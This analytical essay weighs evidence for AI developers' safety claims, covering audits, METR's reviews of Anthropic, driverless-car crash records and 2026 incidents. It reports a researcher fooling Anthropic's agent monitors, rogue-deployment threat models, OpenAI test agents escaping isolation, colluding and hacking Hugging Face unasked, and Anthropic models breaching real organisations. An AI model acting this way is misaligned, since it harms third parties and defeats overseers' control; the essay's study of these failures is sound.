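Cochrane's reviewers found that ordinary measures of study quality, such as whether patients were assigned to the drug at random and whether their doctors knew who got it, didn't explain the bias. A trial can do well on both and still help its sponsor, for example by giving the rival drug in too small a dose. Publishing the full protocol doesn't necessarily prevent this either. Among the most-cited trials, 90% of those with a full public protocol favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one,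 a difference that could easily be chance.

The mechanism applies quite well to AI. Comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW, as in the comparisons described earlier, is like testing a new drug against too small a dose of its rival. If the bias comes from choosing the test, we would expect developers to report their scores accurately, and Epoch AI found that they mostly do.

The size of the effect in drug trials doesn't carry over to AI. AI developers have more control over testing than drug companies do, because they often run the tests themselves instead of paying a hospital to run them. But public models are easier to check independently, since anyone can test one in an afternoon and very few people can repeat a drug trial.

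Few organisations seem to repeat each other's tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. It is often impossible to find out why, because 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the model's settings. Developers left out these details more often than outsiders did.

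### What an auditor would look at

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors, under public supervision, use confidential information to check the leading developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would also compare each company's conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead:

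- The company may have riskier models elsewhere, such as an internal research model with more permissions than the public product.
- The system in use may differ from the system the auditors tested. Relaxing a filter or adding a tool can change the risk even if the model stays the same.
- Safe parts can combine unsafely. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when other software feeds it the same task in pieces.
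- A company can protect its public service well and guard the model itself badly, in which case a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

A deeper audit can establish more. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", with cost estimates they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
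| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to several versions of one system and some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with internal records, interviews and partial access to the model's workings | The auditors reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its own release rules | Problems in anything they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
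| 3. High | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | The company has made no secret training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

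Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. In January they thought these levels might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Even a level 3 audit would leave some things uncertain, and Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques among them. This is the most important limit for a developer that claims to have the safest path to superintelligence. An auditor can confirm that the developer carried out its safety plan, but not that the plan would work on a superintelligence if nobody knows whether it would.

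They also name some practical obstacles. There are too few qualified auditors, and it will be hard to train more quickly without lowering standards. Audits can turn into box-ticking. If audits stay voluntary, only careful developers will bear the cost. Auditors may also depend too heavily on a few clients, as in financial auditing, where firms that got most of their revenue from a few large clients missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. One proposed remedy is a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

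Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits. Three are from METR, and the paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's work among the first audits at level 1. The proposal is therefore also partly a self-assessment, though that doesn't make it wrong.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would not. METR conceded at the time that its methods would not work on a developer that tried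 to game the review.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again including the redacted parts, and thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

A May review by METR (2026) was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, from which METR thought readers could learn little about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

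With only the report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Anyone who heard only that METR had endorsed the conclusion would have badly misjudged the quality of Anthropic's argument.

Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that the company kept private, and METR's review did not cover whether it was right to do so.

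#### The public and private versions of one report

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, shows what access to the private version can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

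"Not yet 2" accurately describes 1.97, but most readers would imagine a lower number. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This would have been very hard to discover without inside access.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

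### METR's two exercises inside the companies

When outsiders check a developer's argument, the developer chooses the questions. In 2026 METR also carried out two assessments of its own.

#### Four companies in February and March

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information such as how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more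 plausible within months.

As part of the exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors can read a model's written reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes and brainstorming in the same way. So the monitoring looked fairly strong against the models of the time, but only while their reasoning stayed readable.

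In a document for its supporters, METR calls its own Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. METR's access does seem to have been unusually deep, but it still had to take some things on trust. For example, part of the case for monitoring rested on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable.

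#### Anthropic from August to October

In the second exercise, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. ETV Bharat reports that METR analysed internal data for about 11 weeks. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of its access, which included scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, records of training compute and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

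METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, it judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about the bottlenecks because its view of them had changed several times as it received more information.

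Zvi adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes the finding somewhat more credible, since people more easily see what they already believe.

However, the public can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who responded for the company, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap". This argument is reasonable, and a secretive start-up could use the same one to justify hiding its method. The redactions leave readers relying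 on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

The exercise is probably the best outside evidence available about the speed of a leading laboratory, but it compares Anthropic with its own past. To show that Anthropic is faster than OpenAI, METR would have to do the same work at OpenAI. The exercise at four companies could in principle support a comparison, but METR's summary describes the companies together and doesn't rank them.

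### When competitors test each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's models. Brundage and colleagues count these assessments among the promising early developments. A rival brings tests the developer hasn't prepared for and has a commercial reason to look hard for faults.

Two companies that publish reports on each other at the same time can both gain by softening their criticism. Neither is likely to show a direct competitor its training methods or security arrangements, so their tests of each other can't go very deep. An auditor who keeps both companies' secrets could compare them more thoroughly.

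### Questions to ask about any outside review

A company can truthfully say that outsiders reviewed its system even if they only used its chatbot for an afternoon. A few questions help distinguish such a review from one in which the outsiders spent a year in the company's offices.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which also helps its other research. Its income therefore doesn't depend on a company's approval, although its future access might. The criticism in its reviews suggests that concern about losing access hasn't silenced it. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay for level 3 audits.

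**Who chooses the scope?** Anthropic's staff interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance, but not the most sensitive ones. An auditor who can follow up any suspicion will find more than an auditor limited to agreed topics. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

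Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that they read only Anthropic's internal report and that their review is relatively lightweight. The review came out two weeks before METR's acceleration assessment and concerns the same company, but it rests on far less evidence.

**Who can block publication?** Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. But when a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews the company allows. If 10 of 20 reviews were critical and companies blocked five of those, 10 of the 15 published reviews would be favourable, and readers would think the companies were doing better than they were. An unconditional veto is much worse than terms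 that at least let reviewers disclose that a company has removed something important, as METR's did in the acceleration assessment.

A review is evidence only about the system as it was during the test, unless auditors also confirm that the public is using the model they examined. At level 2, they would do this by comparing statistical patterns in the model's answers.

### Grades based on public documents

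The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies largely on public information. Such an index has an advantage over METR's reviews of Anthropic because it applies the same criteria to several companies. It also gives those companies a reason to publish more.

The grades mostly measure disclosure and stated policy. A company with an excellent written policy that its staff ignore could get a better grade than one that works carefully and publishes little. In August 2026, an expert grading Anthropic from its public risk report would have read that the speed-up was "not yet" twofold, and could not have known that the claim was stated less confidently in the private version. A low grade is therefore quite good evidence that a company hasn't explained how it keeps its systems safe, while a high grade is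 weaker evidence that the systems are safe, and neither shows which route to superintelligence is safest.

### Promised audits and who falls outside them

Amodei pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman has said OpenAI will match the pledge. This would give outsiders an ongoing view of a company instead of a few weeks with one report. Jurkovic and colleagues did not have that level of access and expect different terms for future work. McCandlish also says that METR's acceleration assessment was separate from the pledge, so its redactions don't show how Anthropic will treat embedded evaluators. The terms will matter more than the title, because even an embedded evaluator can't inform the public if the company can remove the findings.

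The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the same month also provides for an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Brundage and colleagues judge that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only some of the risks from misuse and unintended behaviour. An auditor who checked only compliance with these laws could give a good report to a company that had neglected the other risks.

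Neither Safe Superintelligence Inc. nor iQ Company has signed the accord. Brundage and colleagues limit their own proposal to developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and mostly to those that keep their models private. Starting with the most capable systems seems sensible, but a company that goes straight for superintelligence without releasing anything might not visibly meet the definition until late. Goertzel's network raises a different problem, because a network without an owner has no management to sign a pledge or let auditors in.

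### What a small developer could do instead

An inventor working alone can't pay $300,000 for a level 1 audit, and METR is unlikely to spend 11 weeks on a system that doesn't exist yet. But there are cheaper independent checks, and some give better evidence than a lightly supervised audit of a large company.

The simplest way to give outsiders access is to release the code and the exact settings. METR lists 15 evaluations of models. It did three without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. Publishing the code for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model let ARC Prize find out which parts of the model mattered. Results obtained this way are more credible because the developer doesn't control them.

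An inventor can also preregister a test, which means publishing the plan before running it. The plan should name the task, the rival method, the computing budget for each, and the result that would count as failure. This prevents the inventor from running many tests and reporting only the best. If a method is no better than its rival, and each test has a 5% chance of favouring it by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent tests will favour it.

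An inventor who wants to keep the plan private until the test is over can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that lets anyone confirm later that the plan hasn't changed. But someone could publish hashes of 20 plans and reveal only the successful one, so the inventor should register every hash in one place and report every outcome.

The most convincing option is probably for the developer to invite a reviewer who expects the method to fail. The two could agree on a test beforehand, let the reviewer make the final choice of tasks, and commit to publishing the result whatever it is. Any fee should be the same for either outcome. For Kaplan's network, a sceptic could write harmful instructions for a few of the agents and see whether the other agents caught them. If the sceptic failed to break the system, that result would persuade more people than another white paper, though only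 about a system of that size.

Some inventors will say that their method is too valuable or too dangerous to release. They can show it to one reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, and should give that reviewer an unconditional right to publish the score. A technical solution may eventually be available too. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that hide data even from the machine's operator. These allow testing without the developer and tester revealing the model or the questions to each other. So far this has worked only on small systems that aren't in commercial use, but that may be enough for a lone inventor.

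## Accidents and safety records of systems in use

Once the public is using a system, anyone can count its accidents instead of relying on auditors' predictions of how it will behave. Driverless cars are the best example so far of an AI product whose maker says it is safer than the alternative, because crashes are common enough to count and human drivers are an obvious comparison.

### Waymo's crash record

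Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes how its crashes compare with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences, and include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

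| Crashes in which | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone was injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

The human column is an estimate, which Waymo's researchers build in four steps:

1. They take police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
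2. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles.
3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
4. For injury crashes, they adjust for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

Skipping the second step would make a driverless fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is, because the United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The fourth step raises Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust for unreported airbag or serious-injury crashes, though there are probably some, so those two comparisons may be slightly unfair to Waymo.

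#### Outside checks

Waymo's researchers have published the method in three peer-reviewed papers. According to Waymo's FAQ, the latest covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. So reviewers have examined the method but not the newest numbers. Waymo also publishes its mileage by area and the identification number of every federal crash report it used, so anyone can redo the calculation.

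The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study insurance claims. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A later study of more than 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared only with people driving recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains very little of the difference. These studies are not fully independent of Waymo, since three people who co-wrote the first also co-wrote Waymo's own crash papers.

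The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made a more independent check. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of them while driving themselves, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

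IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, though it used a different method and data from an earlier period. The results for all police-reportable crashes varied more by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. It also counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox, two other driverless car companies. It couldn't calculate a crash rate for either because neither had published its mileage, so Zoox's lower count could reflect safer driving or fewer miles driven.

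#### Deaths and RAND's estimate

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, estimated that a developer would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate that its cars reliably avoid deaths and injuries. Test fleets of that time would have taken decades or centuries to drive that far, so no developer could have done it before putting its cars on sale.

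The lower end of that range follows from the 3/*n* rule. US roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so a developer needs roughly 270 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars do no worse. Waymo has now driven about that far, but not without a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove off. That description gives no reason to blame the Waymo car, but a count that ignores fault has to include the death, and one death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles.

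Passing that threshold would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Estimating their death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take nearly 9 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. If the cars are five times as safe as people, it would take about 44 billion miles, because deaths would be less frequent.

#### Dangers that the crash rate leaves out

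Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The comparison also covers only certain roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

The comparison doesn't include freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It pointed out that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries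 or collisions.

Crash counts leave out near misses and violations such as passing a school bus while its red lights are flashing, which Waymo's cars did at least 19 times in Austin. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the federal road safety regulator is investigating whether a software fix from late 2025 worked, because most of the incidents it has recorded happened after the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The freeway incidents also followed an attempted fix. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures.

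Waymo has very good evidence that its cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. It doesn't have comparable evidence for freeways, and it has twice struggled to fix a specific fault.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla makes a similar claim for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches and stays ready to take over. According to Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which would make driving with the system on eight times as safe.

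The sample is large. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that the figure came from 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* says that Tesla's definition of a major collision involves airbags, which is a reasonably clear test. (Villpress also attributes a different pair of figures to Tesla, 2.9 million miles and 505,000, which would make the system under six times as safe.)

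The comparison is much weaker than the count. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of Tesla's November 2025 release, autonomous vehicle safety researcher Koopman points out that the average American car is, by Tesla's own account, more than 12 years old. A new Tesla has automatic emergency braking and other equipment that many old cars lack, so it should crash less often whether a person or the software is driving. Koopman calls the release "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis".

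Tesla also publishes a comparison with Teslas that people drive themselves, which removes most of that problem. EVwire reports that Teslas in Europe had 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres with the system on, and 627 in 1,295.7 million kilometres of manual driving, a rate 4.1 times as high. EVwire says Reuters independently verified the counts.

This is much better evidence, but it includes only 12 collisions, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 8. In July, with less data, the ratio was 5.2. Drivers also choose when to turn the system on. If they tend to use it on easy roads and take over in snow or at confusing junctions, the system will have a better record than they do even if it drives no better.

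The bigger limitation is that all these figures measure a car and a watchful driver together. Suppose the system alone would cause a major collision every 50,000 miles, and the driver prevents 99% of them. The pair would have one every 5 million miles, close to Tesla's published figure, while the same car without a driver would be far more dangerous than an average human. I am not aware of any published figure that separates the two. Electrek reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the company needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to achieve safe unsupervised driving. Those miles may well help Tesla improve the system, but supervised miles can't show how safe it is without supervision.

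#### The California ruling

A product's name can also be a safety claim. In December 2025 the California DMV found that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly in its marketing (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The DMV was adopting the decision of an administrative law judge who had held a five-day hearing.

Electrek (2026) reports that the judge described the name Autopilot as part of a "long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers. Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV softened the proposed penalty and gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla did so and avoided the suspension.

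The ruling addressed what the names led buyers to believe and didn't settle how often the cars crash. A system could have an excellent record under supervision and still have a name that misleads people into thinking they needn't supervise it. "Safe superintelligence" is also a name, and no regulator has yet asked what a customer or investor would take it to mean.

### What made one record easier to check

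The difference between the two companies' evidence comes down to a few practical things:

| | Waymo | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | Injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments | Major collisions, a category involving airbags |
| What drives | The car, with occasional remote advice from staff | The car and an attentive person |
| Baseline | Human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo drives | The average American driver, or people driving Teslas themselves |
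| Exposure | Driverless miles, area by area | Total miles with the system on |
| Outside access | A list of individual crashes; IIHS did its own calculation | Published totals; Reuters checked the European counts |

Exposure means how much opportunity there was for harm, and for cars the natural unit is the mile. Without exposure data, a crash count can't be converted into a rate, as the Cruise and Zoox figures show. A federal order also helped by requiring companies to report crashes.

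Frontier AI developers haven't agreed on what counts as an incident, and there is no obvious unit of use comparable to a mile driven. An hour of an agent's work could mean sorting photographs or testing a bank's defences. It also isn't clear what the baseline should be, because no group of people does the same work as a thousand agents running at once.

### The 2026 incidents

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

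Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

METR investigated separately and published its findings the same month. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

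The incident contradicts any assumption that the agents were isolated. It does less to undermine OpenAI's published safety statements, since the attack is consistent with the company's 2023 view that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence safe.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules, is more relevant. The 2025 version required sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model with "High" dangerous capabilities. Only models at the next level, "Critical", also needed them during development. OpenAI first rated a model Critical for hacking in September, after the attack. These agents did their damage during a test, so a rule that requires safeguards only before deployment is less reassuring. Someone who had never used an OpenAI product could still have had data on Hugging Face.

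METR's earlier conclusion that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation also still holds, but it applies only when someone is actively investigating. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI hadn't established that its agents were responsible.

#### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the incidents dated back to April. It also reported that malicious software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

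How much this reveals about the models depends on what they knew, though that made little difference to the victims. A model that attacks a real company because its testers told it the target was a simulation has made a different kind of mistake from one that realises the target is real and carries on. In the first case, the failure is mostly the developer's.

The breaches do not bear on Anthropic's claim about the alignment of Claude Opus 4.5, because they involved other models and nobody ran a rival's model through the same faulty tests. Anthropic's low estimate of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could also still be right, but a reader who applied it to the company's models in general would have been wrong within about a year.

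None of these statements turned out to be false. Most were carefully limited to one model or one stage of development, and incidents rarely contradict statements like that. A claim to have "the safest approach" would be harder to defend after a similar incident, although the developer could still reply that every other approach was worse.

#### A problem caught before release

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. If Meta found a serious fault and fixed it before anyone was hurt, its safety process worked, but the count of accidents will be the same as if the concern had been a false alarm.

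### What a count of incidents can show

A single incident can prove that a safeguard failed, a possibility that thousands of clean tests can't rule out. After July, nobody could reasonably say that OpenAI's arrangements for isolating agents were reliable. Incidents also reveal kinds of failure that testers hadn't thought of and show how a company responds when something goes wrong.

Accidents can't show how often safeguards fail unless somebody also knows how many opportunities for failure there were. Because OpenAI's agents were talking to each other, the 700 attacks among 1,200 agents don't establish that 58% of its agents will attack a stranger when given the chance. If one agent's idea persuaded the other 699, this was closer to one failure than to 700, and the next test might produce no attacks or 1,200.

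Comparing developers is harder still, because they differ in what share of their incidents they notice and disclose. Suppose one laboratory has 10 incidents in a year, notices 8 and announces all 8. Another has 40, notices 8 and announces 4. Judged by newspaper reports, the second laboratory looks twice as safe as the first, although it had four times as many incidents.

This problem affects car crash records much less, because a crash that sets off an airbag is hard to miss, and another driver, a police officer or an insurer usually knows about it. When an agent copies a file it shouldn't have, there may be no victim who notices. Anthropic's incidents went back to April but became public at the end of July, so anyone who compared the laboratories' records in June would have thought Anthropic's spring record was better than it was. It would be unfair and counterproductive to rate a company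 that looks for its own failures and reports them below one that doesn't look.

To estimate how many incidents a company misses, its staff or an outside evaluator could secretly plant 100 examples of misbehaviour among the agents' ordinary work and count how many its monitors catch. If the monitors catch 30 of these and find 6 real cases in the same period, the best guess is that there were about 20 real cases in total. This assumes real misbehaviour is as easy to spot as the planted kind, but it may be harder to spot when the agent is trying to hide it. METR's exercise inside Anthropic, in which a researcher played a misbehaving AI, was a step towards this kind of test. If several laboratories published such figures along with the number of hours their agents had worked, outsiders could begin to compare the laboratories.

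A laboratory that has released nothing is at the far end of this scale. Safe Superintelligence Inc. has no products and has disclosed no accidents. Nobody appears to have built Kaplan's network, so it can't have caused any. In both cases, *n* in the 3/*n* rule is zero, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 100%. An inventor who points out that only the big laboratories' systems have attacked anyone is correct, but the absence of attacks by an unbuilt system isn't evidence that it would be safe.

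### Why a clean record wouldn't carry over to superintelligence

Suppose a developer defined the harms, published how many hours its agents had worked, let outsiders count the incidents, and went five years without a serious one. That record would be a good reason to trust its current products, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence from the same developer would be safe.

A safety record covers a particular system in particular conditions. Waymo's cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles when they ran into trouble with freeway construction zones, even though freeway driving is roughly the same job and uses much the same software. The step from today's agents to a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly everything is far larger.

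Present systems may also be safe partly because they aren't very capable. A model that would copy itself to another company's servers if it could has the same clean safety record as one that wouldn't, as long as neither is able to. If both became capable enough to do it, the first would no longer be safe.

Any safety record from today's AI systems most closely resembles Tesla's record for supervised miles, because it reflects the performance of the AI and its human supervisors together. People can usually notice a problem, investigate it and shut the system down. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents, though this took about a week. A superintelligence might be too fast or too subtle for supervisors to keep up with. The relevant figure would then be the safety record of the system operating without supervision, which nobody has measured.

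A developer could reasonably answer that a long trend is some evidence about its next model. If each of its last ten models had been more capable than the one before and had also caused less harm per hour of work, it would be reasonable to expect the same of the eleventh, and probably of the twelfth. The trend is weaker evidence about each later model, and weakest once people can no longer tell whether a model has caused harm, because the record would then look clean whether or not it had.

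A bad safety record with current systems is somewhat better evidence of how a company would handle superintelligence than a good record is. Escaping from a test is presumably easier for a superintelligence than for the agents that have already done it, so a company that can't keep today's agents inside a test would need to explain what will have changed by the time it tests something much more capable. It may have a good explanation, such as a better method of isolation that outsiders have tried and failed to defeat.

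## Whether promises were kept and what regulators found

Nobody has a safety record with superintelligence, but the companies trying to build it have made some promises that were specific enough for outsiders to check. In a few cases, a regulator has examined what a company said about its AI.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for turning such a record into a forecast. If a company has kept *k* of *n* similar promises, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will keep the next one is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company that kept eight cheap promises and broke one expensive one would have a 9/11, or 82%, chance of keeping the next. But if only the expensive one resembles the next promise, the chance is 1/3. A promise to hold back a superintelligence until it is safe might be the most expensive any company has ever made, so the forecast should rest on the company's record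 with other expensive promises.

### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed the following July. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 in three steps:

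1. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording.
2. They collected what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.
3. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it did what it had promised. The two agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

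The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%.

| What the company promised to do | Companies with public evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share such information with the government | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
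| Test for every kind of risk that the commitments name | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
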